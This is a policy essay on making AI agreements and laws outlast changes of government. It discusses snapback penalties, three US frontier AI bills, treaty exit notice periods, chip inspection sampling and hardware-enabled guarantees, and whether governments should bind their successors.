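A president who wanted to leave the agreement would probably start by building data centres at home. Once the chips abroad were a small share of the country's computing power, losing them would hardly matter. The agreement would therefore have to require each government to keep adding to the deposit. The host country would also have to be willing to anger a superpower, and its own government might change. No escrow of AI chips exists, and no country has offered to host one.

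Automatic penalties avoid some of these problems because nobody has to decide to impose them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a "snapback" provision. Any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. All three countries had changed leaders since the deal, so the penalty outlasted the governments that negotiated it.

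The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a "snapback" clause that could restore UN sanctions, but it applied only to Iran. When Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, Iran's main remedy was to stop complying too. A similar clause in an AI agreement would have to penalise both sides, and would need evidence that neither could fake. Heavier penalties would make each government worry more about a false alarm.

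### Three bills before Congress

A president can ask Congress to pass a law, which the next president cannot repeal alone, instead of relying on a financial penalty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for regulating frontier AI.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | Democrat | Democrat |
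| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government standards | Developers need approval before release | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| State laws | Stronger ones stay | Stronger ones stay | Stronger ones stay |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI development.

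Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department makes it vulnerable when the presidency changes hands. A president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, and the replacement could set lax standards or never block anything. The department has already made large changes to its export rules on chips for China without a new law.

Congress could make the regulator more independent, but only to a limited extent. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director told its staff to stop nearly all work, although the law that created it was still in force.

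What happens when officials do nothing may therefore matter more than where in government they work. Under the MONITOR Act's approval system, an unapproved model stays off the market, so a successor who left the regulator without staff would hold up releases, unless the law granted approval automatically after a deadline. If the regulator could only block models, the same neglect would let every model through. A successor could still approve everything quickly under an approval system, but officials would have to sign the approvals, leaving a record for Congress and the courts.

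Some parts of the SAFE AI Act would work without the president's cooperation. The act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and if injured people can sue, a hostile commerce secretary cannot stop them. States could also keep enforcing their own laws. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, says it leaves room for safeguards in Utah and other states.

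Laws that limit the government's own use of AI are harder to enforce, because presidents interpret them. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike with AI-enabled weapons. The War Powers Resolution requires presidents to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days, but in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities". A 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces for more than a week, but that might not cover an AI-enabled attack, which could last an hour and involve no soldiers.

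### Prospects in the next Congress

Congress has moved slowly on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes three Senate AI bills that had no timetable for a vote, including a safety bill from Republican Josh Hawley. Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

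The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, but bills die when a Congress ends, so he will have to reintroduce it after the new one meets in January. Democrats will control the new Congress, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Any frontier AI law before then will therefore need his consent or many Republican votes. A law passed that way would be harder for a later Republican president to disown.

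The FRONTIER Act shows how difficult it may be to keep bipartisan support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed the original version in July, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The Democrat Lori Trahan was a cosponsor. Her revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

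Timing is another problem for the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only 18 months after it was signed. Unless Trump signed it by 20 July 2027, those parts would start under the next president, who could delay the rules or write weak ones before any company had to follow them. British and European governments have found commitments easiest to drop or postpone before they take effect.

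### Notice before leaving an agreement

A treaty cannot stop a determined new government from leaving, but it can make the departure slow and public. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if every party agrees, the parties meant to allow exit, or circumstances have fundamentally changed. A change of government does not count as a fundamental change of circumstances. States therefore usually want an exit clause before they sign.

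Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes a cap on the computing power used to train an AI. A state could leave the agreement on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke bases the notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up if it had bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and had just started building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows 12 months. A signatory that gave notice when construction began could resume larger training runs just as the outsider caught up.

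Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied 86 international agreements in 2010. Finke places a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile of those agreements, so most of them require longer notice.

Finke chose a notice period short enough for a signatory to leave in time if an outsider was catching up. But if a new government wants to leave for other reasons, its partners need enough notice to prepare. A cap on training runs leaves existing data centres standing, so the departing country could start a larger run on the day its notice expired. A partner that had to build a gigawatt site first might need 12 months, so with four months' notice it would start eight months behind. Negotiators could require four months' notice if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was catching up, and a year otherwise.

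Past agreements suggest what notice can achieve:

| Agreement | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended in 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| New START nuclear treaty (2010) | Three months | Nobody used the exit clause; it expired in February 2026 |
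| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after a three-year wait | Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, which it did in November 2020 |

The Paris Agreement came closest to outlasting a successor who opposed it. Trump announced the US withdrawal five months after taking office, but the agreement's rules delayed it until the day after the next presidential election. Biden won that election and rejoined, so the United States was out for only 107 days. But the delay did not keep American policy in line with the agreement. In 2017, the Trump administration began undoing climate rules and stopped payments to the UN's climate fund. When Trump withdrew again in 2025, the initial three-year wait no longer applied, and the exit took one year.

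Requiring a government to give a reason for leaving an agreement does little to constrain it, since it can usually cite new intelligence. George W. Bush, for example, justified leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by saying that it prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states.

A successor might be less eager to leave if the agreement provided another way to loosen the limits. Finke recommends that it last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. A president who thought the danger exaggerated could then argue for easier conditions instead of withdrawing. But if signatories could not agree on conditions, the agreement would end unless they chose to extend it by two years, so a hostile president in office then could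 let it lapse by doing nothing.

### Verification as a warning

Notice requirements do not protect against a successor who stays in the agreement and cheats. Verification helps by letting the other side detect the change in policy. In the earlier repeated game, whether an agreement held at all could depend on the other side detecting the change in time rather than a year late.

Warning that a new government may abandon an AI agreement can come from what inspectors find or from how the government treats them. North Korea ordered international nuclear inspectors to leave in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty two weeks later. An AI agreement could make such signs clearer by treating any refusal to admit inspectors, or failure to fund them, as a violation.

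Finding secret training runs would be harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a registry of chip factories, AI chips and large data centres, which national intelligence agencies would help to police. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of new devices. If they tested a share $p$ of all devices, their chance of picking at least one of $n$ compromised devices would be

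$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one in a thousand devices were tested at random, the chance of testing at least one compromised device would be about 10 per cent if 100 were compromised, 63 per cent if 1,000 were, and 95 per cent if 3,000 were. Random tests would therefore be much better at exposing a successor who planned a large secret training run than one who tampered with a few chips to steal a model or run it without safeguards.

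There is no international registry of AI chips and no body that could run one. Governments would also have to agree on which chips to include, and register the unmonitored ones that companies already own. Inspectors can confirm what happens in a known data centre, but proving that a country has no secret ones requires tracking a large share of its computing power.

### Limits built into the chips

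Hardware could enforce agreed limits even after a successor government stopped cooperating. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee places a second processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. This processor can report what the chip has done or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. Finke describes agreements in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any signatory can halt development by withholding its key.

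If a president left such an agreement, the country's AI data centres could stop working. To restart them, the president would have to break the chips' protection or replace the hardware, because a new law would not unlock the chips.

Replacing the locked chips might not take long. If the total computing power of the chips produced doubled every year, one year's output would be more powerful than all the chips from earlier years combined. A successor who could order chips without the lock would then have more computing power than the locked stock after about a year of production. The agreement would therefore have to control the factories as well, for example with manufacturing equipment that needed authorisation from an international body to make any design other than the locked one. An American president could expel the inspectors from factories in Arizona, but would have less power over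 those in Taiwan, which make most of the world's advanced chips.

*Demonstrating Restraint* discusses "active shields", weapons that work only in response to an attack, and AI models that refuse to help override another country's sovereignty. Both can be replaced, since a later government could build weapons without the constraint or train a different model. One very speculative answer in the paper is a system that automatically disables existing assets if a government starts building unconstrained ones.

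None of this hardware is ready for use between rivals. Engineers may need several years to develop it, and each side would suspect the other of hiding a weakness in the design. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of doing this to encryption standards. Rival blocs could design the chips together, or each could make its own guarantee processor, with the device locking whenever the two processors gave different results. Both blocs would still have to trust the case around the processors.

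The keys also give each country's future leaders power over the other's computers. A new Chinese leader could withhold a key during a dispute over Taiwan, for example, or a new American president could do so during a trade dispute. Hardware that protects an agreement from one country's elections exposes it to political changes in the other, so governments would probably want strict rules on when anyone could withhold a key.

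### Should a government bind its successors?

The objection to these proposals is that voters should be able to change policy. Someone who voted in 2032 to end a pause might find that a president elected in 2028 had given another country the power to switch off American data centres. Thomas Jefferson made a general version of this argument in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that people could not plan or invest if laws kept expiring.

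The objection applies to some devices much more than others. Congress can repeal a statute by the same process that created it, and a president can leave most treaties after a notice period. These commitments can delay a new majority but not stop it. A hardware lock with keys held abroad could stop it completely, so the objection is strongest against the devices that would best bind a hostile successor.

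Restraint can also protect a later government's choices. That government can end a pause in AI development, but it cannot take back a dangerous model the country has already released. This argument is weaker if a rival continues development during the pause, because the successor might then inherit a permanent disadvantage.

Rules may also turn out to be wrong, even if everyone accepted them at first. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, which supports independent testing of AI, told Capitol Releases that "freezing them in place won't work". He was praising the FRONTIER Act, whose use of independent verifiers Fathom favours, but the concern applies to every proposal here. A fixed cap on computing power, for example, can become too loose as well as too strict, since better algorithms let developers build stronger models within the same limit. The technology behind an escrow or a locked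 chip makes mistakes even harder to correct.

A future government may also want stricter rules than its predecessor. A poll commissioned by *Transformer*, where Hashim and colleagues write, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. If the next government wanted stricter rules, a law that protected developers from regulation would hold it to looser ones. For example, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

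That three-year limit is a sunset clause, one of the usual answers to the objection. When it expired, states could regulate again without anyone repealing the federal law. For a federal restriction on AI, a sunset would help a successor who wanted to end it. The 1994 American ban on many semi-automatic rifles, for example, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A sunset can therefore make a commitment more acceptable to voters while making it less credible to a foreign partner.

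A review clause keeps the commitment in force while officials reconsider the details. Congress could require a review of AI safety standards every two years and leave the old standards in place until the regulator adopted new ones. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes", which suits this approach. The weakness of a review clause is that the next government appoints the officials who do the reviewing. The law could reduce this risk by requiring them to publish their evidence before relaxing a standard and by letting states or injured people challenge the decision in court.

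Consent from both parties answers the democratic objection better than either clause, because the successor's party has already accepted the commitment and its voters have had a say. It also makes a successor less likely to want to leave, so the agreement needs fewer penalties. The opposition will usually ask for something in return. It might accept a cap on training runs only if the cap starts higher or ends sooner. A rival country would then have to decide whether it prefers a looser limit that both parties support or a strict one that could end after the next election.
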